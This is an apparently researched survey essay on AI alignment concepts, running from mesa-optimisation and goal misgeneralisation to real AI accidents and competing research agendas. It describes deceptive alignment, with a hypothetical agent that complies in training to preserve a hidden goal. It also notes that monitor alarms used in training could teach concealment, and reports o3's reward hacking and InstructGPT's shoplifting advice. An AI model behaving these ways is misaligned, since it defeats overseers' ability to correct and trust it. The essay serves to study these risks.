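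Some wrong goals may also be easier to learn. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, which selects for passing on genes but produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain is much quicker. People also use contraception and choose not to have children, which serves their own goals but doesn't pass on their genes. Hubinger and colleagues meant this only as an analogy and an existence proof and warned that it wouldn't hold up under close scrutiny.

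The most troubling case in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent on a small grid is rewarded for reaching corner A, but its learned goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five attempts. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two attempts. If the agent goes to B on the first attempt, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. An agent that understood this would go to A on the first two attempts, which would earn it a perfect score in training and leave its goal unchanged, so that it could go to B on the remaining three.

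Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment:

- The agent's goal extends beyond the next change to its parameters.
- The agent can tell that training is selecting for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- The agent expects the threat of modification to end.

More training might correct such an agent's goal, or it might only improve the agent's knowledge of what its trainers reward. Its training score would look the same in both cases. However, looking for chances to defect takes computation, so pressure to compute quickly would favour an agent with the right goal, although nobody knew by how much.

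Hubinger and colleagues called their work "still only speculative" and said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also doubted that anyone could yet test for one, because researchers lacked a precise definition of an optimiser and good tools for looking inside networks. Researchers could, however, test the simpler prediction that an agent with a correct reward will sometimes learn the wrong goal.

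### A coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested that prediction with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points (10), so the reward correctly describes the task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

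In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment. They compared the standard agent with one that moved right at random and with their own method, ACE, testing each on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random movement to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing two candidate goals at once | 65.42% |
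| ACE, after a person chose between the two goals | 71.70% |

The 59% success rate is less impressive when compared with the first row. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can ignore it and still run into it more than half the time. Armstrong and colleagues thought the standard agent's extra 3.6 percentage points probably came from avoiding monsters and holes. They also saw it jump up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

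ACE uses new levels, without receiving any reward there, to produce two reward functions that both fit its training data. A person can then choose between two pictures, one for each goal, and the agent trains further on the chosen goal. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom worked at the company that owns ACE, presented this as a solution to the CoinRun problem. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, although this rate doesn't separate levels where it pursued the wrong goal from those where it died on the way.

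Varying the training levels is a much simpler remedy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents became far better at going for it. But to do this, a designer has to notice that the coin is always at the end of the level, and real environments contain too many such coincidences for anyone to vary them all.

The agent's goal might have been "move right" or "go to the wall", since either would explain its behaviour. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to find out which it was. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on through it every time.

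The agent's two parts complicate that conclusion. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor had therefore learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Hubinger and colleagues' account has one mesa-objective per network, and it's hard to say which of these two would count as the agent's.

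Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games:

- **Shape or colour:** They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time.
- **Keys and chests:** An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and there were twice as many chests as keys in training. When keys outnumbered chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen that showed what it was carrying.

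These results do not show that the agents were mesa-optimisers. A rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" would produce the same behaviour in CoinRun without any search through plans, and Langosco and colleagues said they had not demonstrated learned optimisation. Their results support the claim that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal, but do not test whether deceptive alignment can occur.

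### What counts as the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) say that goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in new conditions is still capable of the intended task, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The capability requirement excludes systems that simply break down in new conditions. A system counts as capable if a small amount of further training, or a change to its instructions, would quickly make it do the task well. A system can meet the definition without searching through plans or representing a goal internally.

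In the main example from Shah and colleagues, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that visited them in that order. The researchers then replaced the expert with one that always used a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. They classify getting stuck as a failure of capability and following the second expert as goal misgeneralisation.

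The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating those results. Better predictions usually make an agent more reliable, but they help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its ratings are biased.

Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten example dialogues in which it evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by first asking for the unknown values. Every example had two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns well. But it had learned to always ask at least one question, so when given $6 + 2$, which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before answering.

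Their least certain example comes from InstructGPT. OpenAI trained this language model with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery shop. If its training questions were mostly innocent, it could have learned to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training. They might have rated the shoplifting advice highly, in which case the fault would lie in the reward. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings for such questions were inconsistent. Whether the advice was an outer or an inner alignment failure therefore depends on how the raters would have judged it, and there may be no definite answer to that.

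Shah and colleagues connect their work to the three specifications of 2018 by calling a gap between the ideal and the design an outer failure, and a gap between the design and the behaviour an inner one. They suggest several remedies, including training on more varied data and keeping several candidate goals so that the system can defer to people when those goals conflict. They note that they built many of their examples to show the problem. The examples prove that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little indication of how often.

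### Models that look the same until people use them

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), an earlier and broader study from Google, showed that a good test score can reveal little about a model. It calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data, which is data of the same kind as the training data but not used in training.

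They trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made in training. The models performed almost identically on the standard test, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A model's rank on the standard test poorly predicted its rank on damaged images.

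A larger, more accurate model had the same problem. Thirty copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on the standard test with a standard deviation of 0.09 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on low-contrast images.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in medical systems. Ten copies of a model for detecting eye disease performed similarly on ordinary test images but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The researchers also built 1,000 genetic models to predict pressure inside the eye, using data mostly from British people. A model's performance on other British people was only weakly related to its performance on people from other backgrounds, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 1 would mean the same ranking.

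D'Amour and colleagues detected underspecification from the variation between models, since a random seed could determine which one worked in a new setting. The CoinRun agents, by contrast, made the same mistake across several seeds. Their training data also left the goal open, but the learning algorithm consistently produced agents that moved right. Someone who trained ten CoinRun agents and compared them would find that they agreed, and might wrongly conclude that they had learned the intended goal.

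### Turner's objections

Alex Turner, who had earlier proposed attainable utility preservation as a way to limit side effects, came to doubt the idea of aligning a system by giving it the right objective to maximise. He told AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, that maximising an objective seemed an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from an advanced system. He developed this view in two essays a year later.

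The first, *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), is about what reward does in training. In REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithms, an agent in state $s$ takes action $a$ and receives total reward $R$. The algorithm then changes the agent's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step and the remaining factor is the direction that makes the action more likely in that state. A reward of 10 changes the parameters ten times as much as a reward of 1. But $R$ only determines the size and sign of the change. The agent need not represent reward at all, let alone try to get more of it.

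Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimiser would choose the reward signal over the pizza. He strongly disagreed with people who expected very capable agents to become reward optimisers. The CoinRun result fits his view, since the coin was the only source of reward and the agents ran past it. It also fits the account of Hubinger and colleagues, who did not assume that a trained system would adopt its base objective.

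The main reply is that Turner's argument depends on the algorithm. In 2023 he added a note limiting it to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the agent doesn't plan with a model of its environment. Langosco and colleagues had used PPO. An agent that plans by predicting the reward of each option and choosing the highest is aiming at predicted reward by design. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Other replies distinguish the training algorithm, which everyone agrees optimises for reward, from the policy it produces.

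The reward hacking that METR found in OpenAI's o3 makes Turner's prediction look less secure. o3 repeatedly pursued a high score instead of completing the task, which is close to how a reward optimiser would behave. However, METR's tests gave it no reward for doing so, so o3 may have learned a proxy, such as getting the scoring program to return a high number. The two explanations suggest different remedies. A system that aims at reward might behave if its trainers could make the reward accurate, but a system that has learned a proxy might keep pursuing it even then.

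Turner's second essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), criticises the strategy of expressing what people want very accurately in an objective, training a system on it, and getting the system to care only about that objective. Turner considers the first step harder than the whole alignment problem. If a capable system searches for whatever scores best, the objective has to be right about every plan the system might find, however strange. For example, suppose an objective rates a million plans correctly except for one disastrous plan, which it rates highest. A system that searches all of them for the best score will choose the disastrous plan, but a system that has learned good habits from the ratings of a few thousand ordinary plans may never consider it.

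Turner sees an objective as a tool for shaping a network during training, and it doesn't need to describe what people want in every case. He would rather ask what kind of training produces a system that makes good decisions. Parents raise considerate children without a complete formula for considerate behaviour, and a training process could likewise work without an objective that would be safe to maximise.

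Some researchers accept much of this criticism but keep a two-part strategy with a weaker second part. They would first specify a good reward and then make sure that the policy does well enough on it in deployment, whether or not that reward is the policy's internal goal. Others use the split to diagnose failures, by asking whether the objective would have given the bad behaviour a high score. If so, the objective needs improving, and if not, the training does. Turner's criticism is much stronger against the three-step strategy than against this diagnostic use, which assumes nothing about how to build a safe system. InstructGPT's shoplifting advice is harder to diagnose this way, because it may be impossible to find out what score the advice would have received.

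Hubinger and colleagues had themselves suggested that preventing mesa-optimisers from forming might make inner alignment unnecessary. Researchers might then also manage with an imperfect base objective, since a system that doesn't search for high scores is less likely to exploit the objective's flaws to an extreme degree.

### The vocabulary in 2025 and 2026

Rohin Shah and Turner later worked together at Google DeepMind and both co-wrote its main safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It traces misalignment to two sources, specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which correspond closely to outer and inner failures.

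The word "knowingly" separates misalignment from mistakes. If an AI agent running a power grid burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, it has made a mistake. A model that gives a convincing answer it knows is false is misaligned. The plan uses "know" very broadly, so a model also counts as misaligned if it has an instinctive bias or if training has taught it to believe sincerely that its developer is wrong. DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary testing and safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from mistakes, so the plan focuses on misalignment and on misuse by people.

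The first of the plan's two lines of defence, training an aligned model, has three parts:

- **Amplified oversight:** AI systems help people judge work that is too difficult for people to judge alone.
- **Guiding the model:** Developers use those judgements to train it.
- **Robust training:** Developers look for the situations in which the model needs oversight, so that it will also behave well in new ones.

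Amplified oversight mainly addresses a wrong objective, while robust training mainly addresses cases where the model learns a wrong goal from a correct objective. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun training levels is a small example of robust training.

The second line of defence, monitoring and access control, is designed for the possibility that training has failed. Developers watch and restrict the model as a company might an employee it doesn't trust, and they don't need to know where a wrong goal came from for this to work. But the plan warns against using the monitor's alarms to train the model, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. Deceptive alignment raises a similar problem, since punishing bad behaviour may only teach a system what its trainers want to see.

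DeepMind's researchers assume that AI capabilities will not jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If that holds, they could test their methods on each generation of AI systems before the next one arrives. They defer the new risks of superintelligence and the possibility that a system's goals drift over time.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make a similar division under different names in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They distinguish goal misspecification, which they equate with outer alignment failure, from goal misgeneralisation, which they explain using CoinRun. They add that both can happen at once.

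| Work | Year | Wrong objective | Correct objective, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | 2019 | Outer alignment failure | Inner alignment failure, if the network is an optimiser |
| Shah and colleagues | 2022 | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |
| *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* | 2025 | Goal misspecification | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Shah and colleagues | 2025 | Specification gaming | Goal misgeneralisation |

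Researchers still disagree about whether learned optimisation is a type of goal misgeneralisation. Shah and colleagues treated it as one in 2022, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the two as separate routes to a wrong goal, partly because a learned optimiser might conceal its goal, while an agent like the one in CoinRun has no reason to. Similarly, DeepMind's 2018 scheme classed reward tampering as a specification problem, but Bengio and colleagues describe it as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation.

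The same confusion of means and ends can be an inner or an outer alignment failure. The agent that hoarded keys had a correct reward but learned to treat a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that people often build this error into the reward, because they reward what they believe will lead to their goals as well as the goals themselves. A designer who gave points for keys as well as chests could get an agent that hoards keys even if its training worked perfectly.

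## Testing the 2016 list against real accidents

Most of the experiments that followed the 2016 paper took place in games and simulations, where researchers could tell exactly what had gone wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, asked whether the 2016 paper's vocabulary also explains the failures of systems in real use. They wrote the short paper for an ICLR workshop, which Dobbe dates to 2020 in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Many citations date the paper to 2023 or 2024 because they posted it online late.

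Raji and Dobbe took three of the five problems, matched each to real deployments that failed, and looked for parts of those failures that the 2016 description leaves out. They did not cover reward hacking or distributional shift.

### Two crashes and safe exploration

In the 2016 paper, safe exploration concerns an agent that learns by trying actions. Raji and Dobbe apply the term to companies that run unfinished self-driving systems on public roads, where the cars collect training data and bystanders share the risk.

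On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
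|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other", and predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back from braking for one second |
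| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Within Uber's braking limits, it needed about 40 metres to stop from 44 mph, a distance it covered in roughly two seconds at that speed.

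These were technical failures, but the NTSB pointed out that people expect a system under development to fail, so the risk depended on the safeguards around it. Uber had recently cut operators from two per car to one, and this operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Managers could check recordings of their operators but rarely did. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking. The crash did not happen in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*.

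Raji and Dobbe make a similar argument, but they overstate when they write that the NTSB declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to the company's safety culture. Its chairman put more emphasis on the company, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes him calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions".

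The Tesla crash happened in Florida in May 2016, when a car using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, drove under a truck that was turning across the highway, killing the car's driver. In *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, the NTSB said the crash was probably caused by the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had let the car driver stop paying attention for long periods. Raji and Dobbe discuss the overreliance but not the truck driver's part.

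"Safe exploration" partly fits the accidents, because the companies were experimenting in public, but neither car was trying out an action to learn from the result. The 2016 paper also warned that an agent might act too quickly for a person to approve its actions, as with the alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact. It did not discuss supervisors who stop watching because the automation usually works. DeepMind's gridworlds tested whether an agent would disable its off-switch or misbehave when its supervisor left. Neither car did these things, and both drivers could have braked at any time.

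### Side effects that begin before a system acts

Raji and Dobbe chose the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve the company's film recommendations, as their example of side effects. Netflix gave contestants its subscribers' ratings with the names removed, but researchers showed that people in the data could still be identified. Subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled its next contest.

The 2016 vocabulary fits part of this case well. The contest scored entries on accuracy and left out privacy, just as the robot's reward left out the vase. But people at Netflix, not the recommendation system, exposed the records when they released the data, so a penalty on the system's actions would not have prevented this.

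Raji and Dobbe extend the argument to harm that occurs while a company builds a model. Developers of face recognition collect millions of faces, often without consent. Poorly paid workers label data that can be graphic or sensitive, and training uses energy that contributes to climate change. The penalties that researchers designed after 2016 apply only once an agent starts to act, so they cannot account for these earlier harms.

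Raji and Dobbe also object to the assumption that designers mean well. A company may know that its product harms people with less money or influence and release it anyway. Netflix faced a lawsuit because American law protects video records unusually strongly. They doubt that Netflix would have backed down without that protection, and note that concern about screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had little effect on companies' decisions.

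The drawback of this wider meaning is that "side effect" now covers problems with little in common. An engineer can try to train a robot to avoid vases, but better pay for data labellers has to come from employers or the law.

### A cancer adviser and scalable oversight

M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM in 2012 on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool based on the Watson system and meant to recommend treatments. The center spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017), and no doctor came to rely on the tool for actual patients. Raji and Dobbe treat this as a failure of scalable oversight. In their account, privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson learned from official guidelines and journal articles, which were a poor proxy for clinical experience.

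The 2016 paper already warned that designers will use an easier signal when the real evaluation is impractical. Raji and Dobbe add that designers should sometimes conclude that machine learning is the wrong tool. They contrast the cancer adviser with Watson's work on genomics, where the data are structured and consistent. They call the genomics work Watson's most successful launch.

According to ITPro's *Big Data news* (2017), the tool was meant to analyse existing medical records. Dark Daily, relaying an investigation by IEEE Spectrum, reports that Watson could not extract information from those records the way researchers had expected. If so, the main obstacle was understanding the records rather than getting access to them.

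One of Raji and Dobbe's examples also has a problem with dates. They describe a cancer drug that US regulators approved in 2018 based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. This is a limitation of a system that learns from large amounts of data, but it cannot explain why the Houston project ended. That happened in September 2016, according to *MD Anderson puts IBM Watson project on hold* (Dworetzky, 2017).

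Dworetzky also reports that people attributed the break to the business arrangement, not to IBM's technology. The audit that Raji and Dobbe cite reviewed procurement and found that the project had bypassed the centre's process for approving IT systems. According to The Cancer Letter's *Is it research or run-of-the-mill IT?* (2017), the project's leader, Lynda Chin, told the auditors that she had not considered the project subject to those rules because it was donor-funded research. The case therefore fits scalable oversight less well than Raji and Dobbe suggest, but it gives more support to their broader point that organisations matter.

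### How far the cases support the conclusions

Raji and Dobbe first conclude that safety researchers should study errors in engineering practice as well as flaws in theory. Their best evidence is the Uber crash. Discarding an object's tracking history and switching off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking were decisions about how to build the larger system, and Amodei had set aside ordinary software faults when he presented the 2016 list. The 2016 definition of an accident could cover these decisions, because it includes other errors related to machine learning as well as wrong objectives and careless training, but none of the list's five problems is about such errors.

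The second conclusion is that researchers should check their descriptions of safety problems against real cases. This is good advice, but Raji and Dobbe make only a small start on it. They picked cases to fit categories they already had. Such cases can show that a category leaves something out, but not how often technical causes dominate. Their closing remark that reports "hardly ever" attribute these failures to a technological malfunction is too strong for a handful of examples. To estimate the proportion, several people would have to independently classify a large set of incidents chosen without regard to their causes.

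Even a careful count could mislead, because accidents often happen only when several things go wrong at once. In Tempe, either better tracking or an attentive operator might have saved Herzberg, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of her death to technical failure. Uber later changed its software so that it kept an object's history after reclassifying it and could brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash. The company also brought back the second operator and monitored operators' attention in real time.

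Their third conclusion is that safety requirements should come from everyone a system affects, with real opportunities to dissent, rather than from a small group of developers and entrepreneurs. This is the most direct challenge to the 2016 paper, which defines an accident in terms of what the designer intended.

However, the narrow scope was deliberate. Amodei and colleagues introduced accidents as "one such potential impact" of AI on society. Raji and Dobbe's criticism applies more strongly to people who later treated the five problems as a complete list of what can go wrong with AI.

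### Reliability is not safety

Dobbe developed the argument using system safety, a branch of engineering that grew out of work on aircraft, weapons and industrial plants. He bases his 2022 chapter on seven lessons from the engineer Nancy Leveson. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. To illustrate this, he notes in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that flying is safe even though weather forecasts are often wrong, because pilots get updated measurements and train for surprises. He adds that a face-recognition system can be extremely accurate and still do great harm if someone uses it to persecute people.

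A better component can make a system worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car's software misses 1 hazard in 100, and a watchful operator misses 1 in 100 of those. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. An upgrade then cuts the software's misses to 1 in 1,000, but the operator sees so few errors that she stops concentrating and misses half of them. Together they now miss 1 in 2,000, five times as many as before the upgrade.

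System safety engineers therefore start from hazards, which are states the whole system should never enter, and work back to requirements for its parts. Whatever controls a process, whether a person or a program, has to meet four conditions:

- It has a goal that includes the safety limits.
- It can act on the process.
- It can observe the process.
- It has an adequate model of how the process behaves.

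The Uber car's sensors detected Herzberg and its brakes worked, so the second and third conditions were largely in place. The car's model was inadequate because the software assigned no default goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Dobbe applies the same test to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-scoring system. The system did not account for how a false accusation would affect a family, and some families lost their homes.

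This approach partly addresses the objection that nobody can write a full specification of a general-purpose AI system, since a list of forbidden states is much shorter than a complete description of good behaviour. But someone still has to foresee the hazards, which is hard for a system that people use for almost anything. Dobbe accepts this and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He would use simpler models, or no AI, in many safety-critical settings. A hospital choosing software can follow that advice, but it is less useful to someone who expects companies to deploy general-purpose systems regardless.

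Dobbe's 2025 brief responds to the International AI Safety Report, which was written by 96 experts. The report defines a system as a setup that combines AI models with other components, such as an interface or filters. Dobbe objects that this definition leaves out the people involved, and so excludes measures such as training requirements and bans. He also finds the report's definition of safety, as avoiding harmful outputs, too focused on the model. He welcomes the report's short endorsement of system safety but notes that the executive summary omits it.

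### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the most recent version of the critique in *Unsafe at any AUC*, whose title refers to a common measure of a model's accuracy. They compare AI development with disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and find the same organisational failures in both, including constant rushing and a reluctance to hear bad news. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem was safe for the 737 MAX because it had worked in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the new plane, pilots did not know this, and two planes crashed.

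Kroll and colleagues do not think a company can fix this just by introducing a "safety culture". Engineers warned against launching Challenger in the cold but had no power to stop the launch. A critic without information, protection or influence may create only the appearance of scrutiny. Similarly, Uber had a camera on its operator, but managers seldom looked at the footage.

This supports the critique as an argument but does not supply the missing numbers. Kroll and colleagues chose disasters in which earlier research had already found organisational causes, and they did not count AI incidents from 2025 or 2026. One of their AI examples also closely fits the 2016 vocabulary. A healthcare model used each patient's past costs as a proxy for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Kroll and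 colleagues call this poor risk perception, and it was, but the model also had the wrong objective function. The reward hacking that METR found in OpenAI's o3 in 2025 is another failure that is hard to explain without looking at how developers train models.

Kroll and colleagues go further and reject questions that treat risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself. Their history does not support rejecting these questions. Chernobyl shows that institutions matter to reactor safety, but it is not evidence about whether a very capable system could learn and pursue a wrong goal. If one could, a company that ignored bad news would be more likely to miss the problem.

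### Who sets the terms

The dispute reached the journal *Science* with *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023). Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House science office. They observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models, and Lazar and Nelson worried that governments would adopt a technical agenda that was already inadequate. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit both the current and the potential dangers of advanced AI.

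Raji and Dobbe had asked researchers to widen their vocabulary. Lazar and Nelson were also arguing about money and authority, because whoever defines safety influences which research gets funding. Their claim that only a sociotechnical approach can limit AI's dangers is a strong one, however. Such an approach may be necessary, but a well-run institution would still need technical methods to find out whether a model behaves differently when observed.

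Some critics think the wider definition makes the term useless. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana calls it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put human extinction and the diversity of generated images under one heading. The two do need different expertise, and an organisation that reports progress on "safety" should say which kind. But his comparison leaves out the cases that Raji and Dobbe chose, which include a fatal crash on a public road, a safety problem by anyone's definition.

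Others want to keep the wider field together. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* acknowledges past conflict between the two camps but finds significant overlap in their goals, and proposes research that would serve both. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad conception that includes bias, misinformation and privacy, and recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. People who accept that principle can still disagree about priorities, because they would have to compare existing harms with a catastrophe of unknown probability.

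## Judging research by its effect on extinction risk

Raji and Dobbe thought the 2016 list neglected people whom AI was already harming. Other critics worried that Amodei and Olah may have passed over problems that matter more for human survival, if they chose the five problems partly because mainstream researchers already found them reasonable. Pressure to appeal to mainstream researchers also affected later lists. Hendrycks has said that many of the academics he wrote "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" for would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk (human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe).

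### MIRI's eight topics

MIRI published the first alternative list in July 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) asked how to keep learning systems aligned with their operators' interests as the systems become more intelligent and autonomous. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between this agenda and its theoretical agenda of 2014. In the slides for a talk that August, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), the same four researchers said the new agenda assumed that future AI might closely resemble present machine learning and that human-level AI might arrive soon.

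| Topic | What a solution would do | Closest of the five problems |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training examples leave an answer open, and ask a person | Distributional shift |
| Robust human imitation | Do what a trusted person would do, given time to think | None |
| Informed oversight | Act in ways that an overseer can assess accurately | Scalable oversight |
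| Generalizable environmental goals | Put a sandwich in the room instead of fooling the camera | Reward hacking |
| Conservative concepts | Make an ordinary screwdriver, not a tiny one that technically qualifies | None |
| Impact measures | Build a house without stripping the neighbours' houses for materials | Side effects |
| Mild optimization | Stop once the goal is achieved well enough | None |
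| Averting instrumental incentives | Have no reason to deceive operators or compete for resources | None |

The overlap is looser than the table suggests. Scalable oversight in 2016 was mainly about how to train systems when people can judge only a small share of their work. Informed oversight concerns a system that can mislead its judge even when human judgement is plentiful. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a system that writes novels. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person grading it, it can copy an obscure book and reword every sentence, which is easier to do than to detect. They discuss a proposal to train the system to submit a list of the works it drew on with each novel, and to reward informative reports even when they lower the novel's grade. Nobody knew what such a report should contain to reveal kinds of cheating that the designer hadn't thought of.

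Taylor and colleagues also set a higher standard for success. They wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", so a method that is right 95% of the time would not be enough. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it would predictably fail on a much more capable system.

The KWIK ("knows what it knows") framework shows what such a guarantee requires. The system keeps a set of rules that fit everything it has seen, and answers only when they all agree. Suppose it is trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, using photos in which every Soviet tank is in sunshine and every American tank is under cloud. The rules "go by the type of tank" and "go by the brightness" both fit. When the system sees an American tank in sunshine, the two rules give different answers, so it asks a person, and the person's answer eliminates one of them. In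 the simplest case, with $N$ possible rules and no errors in the labels, the system asks at most $N-1$ questions and never gives a wrong answer. But this works only if the set includes the right rule, and researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of rules, not for anything as complicated as a neural network.

Mild optimization has no counterpart among the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A system told to make 1,000 paperclips could use every available resource to become slightly more certain that it had made them. Telling it to accept any plan with a 99.9% chance of success may not help, because the first such plan it finds could be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. Taylor had earlier proposed a quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of plans. If the highest-scoring of 10,000 plans is disastrous, a maximizer will always choose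 it, while a quantilizer will choose it 1 time in 100, which is still far too often for a catastrophe. The method also needs a starting set of plans in which almost all are safe and about 1 in 100 would do the job, and such a set is hard to define.

Researchers could have started on some of this work immediately. For mild optimization, Taylor and colleagues suggested building Atari-like games with exploitable glitches, then testing which agents score well without using them. They still described their agenda as less concrete than that of Amodei and colleagues, and considered both valuable. Both lists focus on whether a system serves its operators. Andrew Critch, one of MIRI's four authors, later came to think this focus was inadequate for preventing extinction.

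### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. One explanation they offered is that most relevant work also applies to smaller, more concrete problems, so researchers describe the work in terms of those problems. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and did not try to show that extinction was likely.

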